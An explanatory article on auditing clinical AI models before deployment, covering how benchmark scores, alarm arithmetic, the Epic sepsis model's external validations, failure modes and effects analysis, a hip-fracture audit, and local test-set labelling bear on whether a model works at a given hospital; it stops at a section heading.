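# Auditing Medical AI for Reliability Before Deployment: Why It Is Still Custom Work and What Accessible Tools Would Need to Provide

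## What a benchmark score says about a clinical model, and what it leaves out

Clinical AI models take in data about a patient and return something a clinician may act on, such as a mark on an X-ray where a lung may have collapsed or a number for how likely the patient is to develop a dangerous infection. A pre-deployment audit is a structured search for the conditions under which such a model fails at the place that plans to use it, carried out before the model affects care. There are many models to audit. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 4 September 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology.

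*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) groups clinical AI tools by whether they diagnose from images or traces, predict future events, write text, run operations such as bed management, or deal with patients directly. The measures below apply to the diagnostic and predictive tools.

### How a model gets its score

Developers train a model on past cases with known answers, adjusting it until its outputs match those answers. Before training, they set some cases aside as a held-out test set. They then count how often the finished model is right on these cases, to check that it has not merely memorised the training answers. A benchmark is a fixed, shared test set with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models.

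A good result on held-out cases shows that the model has learned a pattern that carries over to new cases from the same source, which usually means the same hospitals, machines and record-keeping habits. Abdelqader and colleagues write that this kind of test almost always overstates performance in real use. Even so, clinical systems usually get the go-ahead based on a single accuracy figure from a held-out set, according to *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a wider set of tests.

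Most of these models produce a score, and someone has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the model raises a flag. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the model leaves unflagged. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, ran a Siemens chest X-ray tool on films from 499 consecutive patients. The tool attaches a confidence from 1 to 10 to each finding, and the manufacturer had preset it to show only findings at 6 or above. At that setting, it caught 83% of lung lesions with a specificity of 83%. When only findings at 10 were counted on the same films, specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity fell to 28%.

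The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Because the AUROC measures ranking, a ward cannot use it to estimate how many alarms to expect.

The score also depends on which patients are included in the test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs, on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters and 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two thirds of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency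 department without being admitted, and most of these patients were presumably easy to distinguish from those with sepsis.

The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the condition. Halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Some scores look like risks but are not, and Dutta and colleagues point out that a 60 on their sepsis model's 0–100 scale does not mean a 60% risk.

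### The arithmetic of alarms

Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is the measure that affects clinicians most directly. It falls as the condition becomes rarer, and the drop can be large.

A hypothetical hospital reads 40,000 chest radiographs a year, and 2% of them show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A vendor offers it a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The detector would flag 720 of the 800 radiographs that show a collapsed lung and miss 80. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 39,200, which is 1,960. The hospital would get 2,680 flags a year, or about seven a day, and 720 of them, or about two a day, would be correct. The positive predictive value is therefore about 27%.

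Now suppose that the vendor had tested the same detector on 2,000 films, half of them positive:

| | Vendor's test set | Hospital's year |
|---|---|---|
| Films with a collapsed lung | 1,000 | 800 |
| Films without | 1,000 | 39,200 |
| True alarms | 900 | 720 |
| False alarms | 50 | 1,960 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 27% |

The detector is identical in both columns. With *p* for the share of films that show the condition, the general rule is:

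positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Plain accuracy is even less useful here, because the detector is right on about 95% of the hospital's films, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 98%.

Some real test sets are half positive. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* reports tests of two image-reading AI models on 2,000 public radiographs, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The more sensitive model detected 88% of the positives, and 55% of its flags were correct, which implies a specificity of about 28%. On the hypothetical hospital's films, only about 2% of its flags would be correct, hardly better than picking films at random.

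Test sets used for regulatory clearance can also over-represent positive cases, though less severely. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a society of regulatory professionals, lists the figures for BriefCase, a tool that flags suspected collapsed lungs: 139 positives among 619 films, a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%. About three quarters of its flags on that set would have been correct. If 2% of films were positive, about 17% of its flags would be correct.

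Tests on ordinary hospital X-rays confirm this arithmetic. Of the 499 patients in Niehoff and colleagues' study, 10 had a collapsed lung. The Siemens tool found 7 of them and raised 23 false alarms, so 23% of its flags were correct. In their routine reports, radiologists also found 7 of the 10, and 78% of their positive calls were correct.

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested another commercial detector on 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria, 2.2% of whom had a visible collapsed lung. It did better than the hypothetical detector, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, but just under half of its flags were correct (19 true, 21 false). All the patients had also had a CT scan, so disease was probably more common in this sample than among a hospital's chest X-rays in general. If so,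 the share of correct flags would be lower in general use.

A rare condition inflates negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites an emergency department sample in which an AI's negative predictive value for collapsed lung was 99.7%. Only 4 of the 346 films showed a collapsed lung, and the AI caught 3 of them. Because there were so few cases, the value would have been 98.8% even if the AI had flagged nobody.

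Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Three false alarms for every real one may be acceptable if a flag only moves a film up the radiologist's reading list, but probably not if it pages a surgeon at night.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of a clinical model performing worse than its vendor reported is a sepsis alarm. Sepsis accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Its early signs are vague and early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would be very useful. Epic Systems, a leading American vendor of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis in 2018. Version 1 was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of items from the patient's record, and it produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, and hundreds of hospitals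 began using the model.

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and published the result in 2021. The AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, about 7%. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives the hospital's own alert threshold as 6. At that threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases but raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations, and only 12% of those alerts were right. Staff who responded only to the first alert on each patient would still have had to evaluate eight people to find one case. Clinicians had also caught most of the sepsis patients the model identified on their own. Only 183 of those patients, 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received antibiotics in time.

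The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why Epic's figure was so much higher. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. That seems fair, but only the Michigan figure helps show whether clinicians would learn anything new from an alert.

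The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later analysis of the timing problem in 77,000 adults. When the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model's scores reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, through the tests and treatments they had ordered.

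Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Single hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Vendor figures are not always this far off. For Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, the same review found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

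Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the ones before, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare them, they found the score at each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

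| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This is a real improvement over version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues' results are a little less reassuring on that point. At Mass General Brigham, cutting off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, but cutting them off at the first lactate test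 lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

The differences between the rows matter more to a hospital that is considering buying the model. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer there. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, probably far fewer. For the 60% figure, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are included, the model caught about 42%.

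A benchmark result also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 both ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine. The usual per-patient method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. That gave an AUROC of 0.86, with 14.5% of flags correct. The other method judges the scores hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. That gave an AUROC of 0.62, with 4% of flags correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

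Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay, and most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. But the 0.62 is probably towards the low end. Tufts ran the model without retraining it, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 when they evaluated individual scores over a four-hour horizon.

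The two teams also differ on how to handle the false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, such as for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have mattered.

Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

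### What the audit has to find out

A benchmark score leaves a hospital with at least four questions:

- **These patients.** How common is the condition here, how sick are the people who have it, and is there some group, perhaps one that no label in the record identifies, for whom the model does much worse?
- **This equipment.** Do the local scanners, laboratories and record systems supply what the model expects? A blood count that arrives after the first hour is enough to disable the sepsis model for that hour.
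- **This threshold.** What will the chosen score catch and miss here, and how many false alarms will come with it?
- **This workflow.** Will the flag arrive before the clinician already knows, and will anyone be able to act on it?

A pre-deployment audit is an attempt to answer these questions for one model at one site. It includes local validation, which measures the finished model's performance on the site's own data. An average over local patients can hide as much as an average over any other group, so auditors also look for failure modes, which are describable kinds of case where the model errs more than its overall score suggests. In Basar and colleagues' study, the share of flags for lung nodules and masses that were correct ranged from 13% at one hospital to 69% at another. Local validation would reveal a figure like 13%, but someone would still have to work out which images were causing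 the false alarms.

Benchmark testing compares models on fixed data, so the result is the same for every hospital. Regulatory review assesses whether a product is acceptable for its stated use across a whole market. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends validation at three or more geographically diverse US sites, which leaves open how a model will perform at other sites. Monitoring starts once the model is running and checks whether performance declines as patients, equipment and practice change. It can't protect the first patients the model is used on, and Abdelqader and colleagues write that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

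In practice, the distinction between audit and monitoring can be unclear. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, before their hospitals had decided whether to use it. Wong and colleagues collected their data after version 2 had gone live. They would have preferred to test both versions silently first, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

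## Defining the intended use, the existing evidence and the possible failures

Before anyone runs the model on local data, the auditor writes down which patients the model is for, what its output will trigger and which of its errors would do the most harm. The auditor then collects what the vendor and the regulators have already established, and lists the ways the model could still fail.

For the hypothetical hospital that wants a collapsed-lung detector, the opening statement could be as short as this:

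- **Patients.** Adults who have a frontal chest X-ray while sitting or standing.
- **What a flag triggers.** The film moves to the top of the radiologist's reading list. A radiologist still reads every film, flagged or not.
- **Worst error.** The detector misses a large collapse, and the film waits for hours while the patient gets worse.

Under this statement, intensive care could not simply start using the detector too, because its patients are usually lying down. In that position, escaped air tends to collect at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see on a frontal film. If the detector's flags were used to page a surgeon instead, the worst error might be a false alarm that led to a chest drain (a tube through the chest wall that lets air out) in a patient who didn't need one.

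Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, separate a tool's intended use from its intended impact. The developer states the intended use, as regulators require, specifying the condition, the patients, the setting and the people who will act on the output. The auditor then checks whether the hospital's plan fits within it. The intended impact is what the tool should improve, which the hospital is usually better placed to define. One hospital may want collapsed lungs treated sooner at night, while another wants a shorter reading backlog, so the same test result could count as a success at one and a failure at the other. Liu and colleagues also ask the auditor to name any outcomes so severe that they should never happen, comparable to surgery on the wrong limb.

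### What US clearance establishes

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A cleared device therefore comes with a stated intended use and some performance testing that FDA reviewers accepted, but usually not with evidence that patients did better.

Lunde (2026) took the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and searched for trials and publications linked to each:

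| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient-centred outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the studies Lunde found, 62% were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and few subgroup analyses. Lunde blames financial incentives, the difficulty of running multicentre trials, and the equivalence route, which gives makers little reason to run such trials.

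These counts probably miss some evidence, because a trial registered under a research name is hard to link to a product. Lunde also found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices, which seems low given how many accuracy studies of commercial products exist. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes as these counts show, they would be about 2% of the total.

Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis by an Australian radiologist, notes that randomised trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky, which makes a practical case for letting devices onto the market without them. The FDA already allows this for low- and medium-risk AI, as long as someone monitors it afterwards. But the thesis also describes how American breast-screening programmes widely adopted an older generation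 of computer-aided detection in the 1990s and 2000s because of good laboratory results. The expected benefit to patients did not appear, and the software may have done harm. Since most products will never have a randomised trial, Oakden-Rayner argues for getting more out of testing before use.

The most useful details in a clearance summary for an auditor are how many sites supplied the test cases, what share of the cases were positive, which threshold the maker used and whether it reported results for any subgroups. In the BriefCase summary, for example, the high share of positives suggested that a smaller proportion of the tool's flags would be correct in ordinary use. The auditor adds whatever the summary leaves out to the list of things to test locally.

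### The disclosures that US hospitals are about to lose

Many predictive tools built into health records never go through FDA device review, so they have no clearance summary. The main federal source of information about them has been a disclosure rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that runs the certification programme for health-record software.

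Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show its users 31 "source attributes". People often compare these to a nutrition label, or call them a model card. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them, they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and intended patients
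- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

That list is close to what an auditor would write. It would have shown a hospital, for instance, whether a sepsis model had learned from billing codes or from a clinical definition. The same rule required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

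Both duties end on 28 December 2026 under HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that ONC finalised on 26 October. As recently as December 2024, ONC had urged clinicians in a flyer, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), to tell their managers and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

According to Nonalgorithmic, the government's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The agency's head, Tom Keane, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

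Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion, based on $108.1 million a year continuing indefinitely and discounted at 7%. This estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so we cannot tell from it what the model cards cost.

A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the people who need the cards are the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who read them before a tool goes live. ONC kept the removal of the model cards in the final rule, though it gave way on other points. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says it proposed to remove 34 criteria, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification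 requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least on auditing. Few clinicians probably open a model card on a night shift, but that has little bearing on whether a purchasing committee needs one. Leaving safety to the FDA doesn't help with tools the FDA does not review. The cost argument is harder to judge without a separate figure for the cards.

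Hospitals can still get the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may have to take what the vendor offers. Small hospitals are also the least able to reconstruct the missing information through their own tests.

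### What the EU AI Act will require

European law is slowly moving towards more disclosure. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats most diagnostic software as high-risk, because that category includes any AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessor's approval under medical device law.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their training and test data, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Their instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could reduce its accuracy. Under the Act, hospitals that use these systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative, keep the logs for at least six months, and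 report serious incidents.

The Act as passed applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed that the Act no longer apply directly to medical devices and that medical device law impose most of the requirements instead. Because the rules may have changed since then, a hospital should check the current position before it writes a date into a contract. On either date, a European hospital that buys a detector in December 2026 can't yet demand these documents under the Act. It has to rely on existing medical device law and, like an American hospital, on its contract.

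### The medical algorithmic audit, stage by stage

After collecting the documents, the auditor needs a method for turning them into a list of tests. Liu and colleagues' framework is a common reference point. They adapted it from Raji and colleagues' general scheme for auditing AI inside companies, and it has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It is meant for hospitals as well as developers. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can change which patients the model is used for and what staff do with the output.

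The framework is built around failure modes, and Liu and colleagues define errors broadly. They count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed method, since the same method will probably give wrong answers later. They also warn that a model can match radiologists on average and still make different mistakes. Between 60% and 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image, or searching less carefully after finding one abnormality. A model doesn't tire or stop early, but it may rely on something irrelevant, such as a surgeon's pen marks on the skin around a suspected melanoma. A hospital's existing safeguards were developed to catch human mistakes and may miss errors like this.

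**Scoping** produces the two statements described above.

**Mapping** covers both the model and the care around it. To map the model, the auditor traces how data gets from the scanner or record to the software, and looks up known problems with this product and similar ones. To map the care, the auditor needs help from someone who knows the clinic, or must know it already. The auditor follows a patient through the care pathway and notes what could go wrong before the model runs, what would happen after an error, and who could notice it. The stage ends with a ranked list of risks.

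**Artifact collection** means gathering the vendor's earlier evaluations, a description of the training data, a data-flow diagram that includes any cases the software discards, and the model's version number. Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the training data. Vendors guard it, it is often enormous, and a model can make almost no errors on its training cases while doing badly elsewhere. A good description of the data is more useful because it shows which kinds of patients were scarce.

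The auditor rarely needs the model's code either. Most of the benefit comes from submitting new cases and seeing the outputs, which Liu and colleagues call a black box audit. They think developers should provide a way to do this. If a vendor refuses, the hospital can't do most of the tests that follow, so it makes sense to agree on this access before signing the contract.

During testing, the auditor looks for patterns in individual errors, measures performance in specific patient groups, and alters inputs to see which changes make the model fail. Liu and colleagues call this the hardest stage to standardise, because the risks differ between systems.

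At the **reflection** stage, the hospital decides whether to accept the errors and add human checks, keep the model away from certain patients, change how it acquires its images, or not use the model at all. A developer can also retrain the model or move its threshold. Staff can only keep the model away from a group of patients they can recognise beforehand, and Liu and colleagues worry that doing so could create a two-tier service in which some patients always get the worse version. They suggest that everyone involved agree in advance on a minimum performance level below which the model is withdrawn immediately, which avoids an argument when performance has already dropped. The audit ends with a written report and a plan for the next audit.

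### Failure modes and effects analysis

The ranked list of risks comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to anticipate faults. The team lists what could go wrong, then scores each item for severity, expected frequency, and how likely staff are to catch it before it does harm. They combine the three scores, usually by multiplying them, into a risk priority number.

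The table below has three rows for the hypothetical detector. The severity and occurrence scales run from 1 to 4 and follow those in the hip-fracture audit described below. A severity of 4 means possible injury or death, and an occurrence of 4 means several times a day. A detection score of 4 means that staff would probably not notice the failure. The scores are illustrative, and a real team would debate them.

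| What goes wrong | Likely cause and effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a collapsed lung in a patient who has no chest drain yet | It learned to recognise drains instead of escaped air; the film waits and treatment starts late | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| The detector flags a normal film | It mistakes a skin fold for the edge of the lung; a film jumps the queue | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
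| Films from one X-ray room never reach the detector | A software update changed a label that the detector uses to select films; staff take the silence as a negative result | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |

The first row is based on a real collapsed-lung detector. Liu and colleagues report that its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on films that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on films that did not. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whose doctors already knew about the problem.

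The occurrence scores in the first two rows are based on the detector's 80 misses a year (about three every two weeks) and 1,960 false alarms (about five a day). False alarms are more than 24 times as common as misses, but they rank last because the radiologist dismisses each one on opening the film.

The third row covers films that never reach the detector. This isn't a model error, and no accuracy test would find it, because those films never get into the results. Its rank also depends heavily on the detection score. Without that score, the priorities would be 12, 8 and 6, and the missing films would drop from second place to last. The hip-fracture audit sensibly left out the detection score because staff could not easily have caught most of the risks in the existing workflow, so nearly every row would have had the same score.

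A failure that could kill someone but happens at most once in six months might get a priority number of 4 × 1 × 2 = 8, the same as the false alarms, though few clinicians would consider the two risks equal. Another team might also score the same failures differently, and any team can leave a failure off the list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They advise against treating the priority number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk, and recommend using it only to decide what to look at first.

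In this case, the hospital would first have someone mark which local films show a chest drain, so that it can measure the detector's sensitivity on those without one. It would also compare the number of films each X-ray room takes in a week with the number the detector receives. The second check could take an afternoon and needs no radiologist.

### The hip-fracture audit

The worked example for this framework is an audit of a model for detecting fractures at the top of the thigh bone on emergency department X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published the audit in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, and it is also the last part of Oakden-Rayner's thesis.

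The model was excellent by the usual measures. The researchers had trained it on films from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and compared it with five radiologists on 400 other films from the same hospital, half of which showed a fracture. The model had an AUROC of 0.994, and the radiologists 0.969. On films from Stanford University's medical centre in California, the model's AUROC was 0.980 (95% confidence interval 0.931 to 1.000). Many evaluations would have stopped after finding that a model outperformed specialists and still performed well on films from another continent.

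The audit began with the intended use. The model would detect fractures, and a positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team, with further imaging if necessary. The intended impacts were faster admission and surgery, less unnecessary imaging, less use of emergency department resources and, eventually, healthier patients. The auditor then scored the risks for severity and occurrence, and obtained the model, its design documents, the earlier test results, and the validation and test films. The films came with saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the model's output.

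The auditors then examined the errors one by one. Films with abnormal bones or joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease (which deforms bone) or a misshapen femoral head, appeared among the errors more often than expected. No existing label identified these films, so the auditors needed an extra round of labelling to find every hip with such an abnormality, including those the model had got right. The error rate in this group was 50%, compared with 2.5% across the whole dataset.

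An average can easily hide a group like this. If abnormal bones appeared on 1% of films, a 50% error rate among them would add only half a percentage point to the overall figure. The group was probably small in this dataset, so the 50% is likely to be imprecise. Liu and colleagues caution that subgroup results of this kind are for finding possible problems and should be confirmed in a larger sample. Even if the true rate were a quarter of the measured 50%, it would still be far worse than the average.

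The tool also made surprising individual errors, including missing a fracture that any clinician would have considered obvious. Such mistakes may do less direct harm than subtle ones, because a doctor looking at the film would probably catch them. But they can still reduce trust in the tool, and the audit's severity scale classed an extreme loss of trust as catastrophic, alongside injury and death.

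The other major finding was that the model's operating point had shifted substantially at Stanford. The model still ranked fractures above healthy hips, so the AUROC stayed high, but the threshold chosen in Adelaide no longer gave the same balance of sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose, for example, that a model flags every film that scores above 0.5, and that every film at a new hospital scores 0.2 lower than a similar film at the old one, perhaps because the X-ray machines process images differently. The order of the films is the same, so the AUROC is too. But a fracture that would have scored 0.6 at the old hospital now scores 0.4, and the model does not flag it. The new hospital could fix this by using local films with known answers to choose its own threshold, but it would first need to know that there was a problem, and the AUROC alone would give it no reason to look.

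The audit recommended further monitoring rather than a simple pass or fail, because the model produced false positives in patients with deformed hips. If monitoring confirmed this failure mode, the audit suggested changing the intended use to exclude these patients. That seems workable when the deformity is already in a patient's notes, but it would not help patients whose deformity is first discovered on the X-ray the model analyses.

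A computer can quickly calculate an AUROC or draw a saliency map. Most of the rest of the audit took expert judgement: working out what a missed fracture would lead to, recognising that several errors involved Paget's disease, going back through the films to label every abnormal hip, and deciding which risks were tolerable. Oakden-Rayner, who carried out the audit, is a radiologist who also works in machine learning, and few hospitals have someone like that on staff. Liu and colleagues leave open who should do these audits, and note that standard medical training does not teach the necessary mix of clinical and computational skills. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that every imaging practice appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI regularly, though people in Australia and the UK have raised concerns that clinicians with this training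 are rare.

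## Building a local test set and measuring performance on it

Most of the tests on the auditor's list need local cases with known answers. The hypothetical hospital can get these by randomly sampling recent films from its own archive that fit the intended use. Excluding blurred films or patients with incomplete records would make the test cases easier than the ones the AI will handle in practice.

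Several films may also come from one patient. Someone with a collapsed lung may have an X-ray every day until the lung re-expands, so twenty positive films might come from only five people. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a consensus guide to measuring the performance of image-analysis software, lists failure to account for this overlap as a common flaw. Keeping only each patient's first film avoids the problem. It also suits this detector, because the first film is usually taken before any chest drain is inserted.

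The test set must not include cases the model was trained on, or the test will partly measure memory. This leakage can happen even when a hospital buys the model, because the hospital may have supplied data to the vendor years ago or retrained the model on its own records, as users of version 2 of the Epic sepsis model can. The auditor should ask which sites and dates the training data came from, use only films taken after those dates, and leave out patients whose data were used in training. A milder form of leakage occurs when the auditor picks a threshold because it does well on the test set and then reports performance on the same films.

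### Where the answers come from

Radiology reports are the easiest source of labels for a test set, since a radiologist has already written one for every X-ray. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reports match the images. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the report labels, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative in the image labels.

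Reports and images can yield different labels without either source being simply wrong. Someone who writes a report knows the patient's history and may leave out a finding that doesn't matter, while someone who sees only the image may be unable to tell an infection from fluid. Labels can also be consistent without being valid. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), the two readers of the reports agreed at 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement between the reports and the images was only about 0.22.

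The choice of labels changed the models' results. Average AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the reports. For atelectasis (airless areas of lung), the rankings of one family of models were almost unrelated under the two sets of labels, so which of those models a hospital bought could easily have depended on the labels it used. Rankings for fluid around the lung hardly changed. There were too few cases of collapsed lung for the same analysis.

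Software that extracts labels from reports adds its own mistakes. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) puts the accuracy of such labels 10–30% below the figures first reported. The labels also depend on which part of the report the software reads. Fytas and colleagues found agreement of only 0.31 between labels from the "findings" and "impression" sections of the same reports in a public American collection.

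An expert panel can catch what the reports omit, but its members disagree too, and their time is expensive. If the hospital can't afford a third reader to settle disputes, it could count a film as positive when either of two readers does. In the Cambridge data, that rule came close to the senior radiologist's decisions for atelectasis and consolidation. Requiring both readers to agree did badly for atelectasis. Panel members shouldn't see the detector's output, because it could sway their readings.

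Labels based on later outcomes can miss collapsed lungs, even though they look more objective. If the auditor counted a film as positive only when the patient received a chest drain within a day, the many small collapses that heal without a drain would count as negative. So would collapses that the doctor overlooked, which means the labels would repeat the human misses that the detector is supposed to prevent.

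### When only some patients get the confirming test

A CT scan shows a collapsed lung much more reliably than an X-ray, but most patients never have one. Suppose that half of the patients whose films the detector flags have a CT, and a tenth of the others. Doctors don't need to see the flags for this to happen, because whatever looks suspicious to the detector may look suspicious to them too. The hospital's year would then look like this:

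| | All films | Films with a CT |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, flagged | 720 | 360 |
| Collapsed lung, not flagged | 80 | 8 |
| No collapse, flagged | 1,960 | 980 |
| No collapse, not flagged | 37,240 | 3,724 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Specificity | 95% | 79% |

Restricting the audit to patients who had a CT would introduce verification bias, making the detector look better at finding collapsed lungs than it is and much worse at recognizing healthy ones.

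Counting each scanned patient twice if the detector flagged the film and ten times if it didn't would restore the true figures. This assumes that, among films with the same detector result, the decision to scan had nothing to do with whether the lung had collapsed. That is doubtful, since breathless patients are more likely to get a scan. A safer approach is to have the panel read a random sample of films from patients who had no CT.

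### How many films the hospital needs

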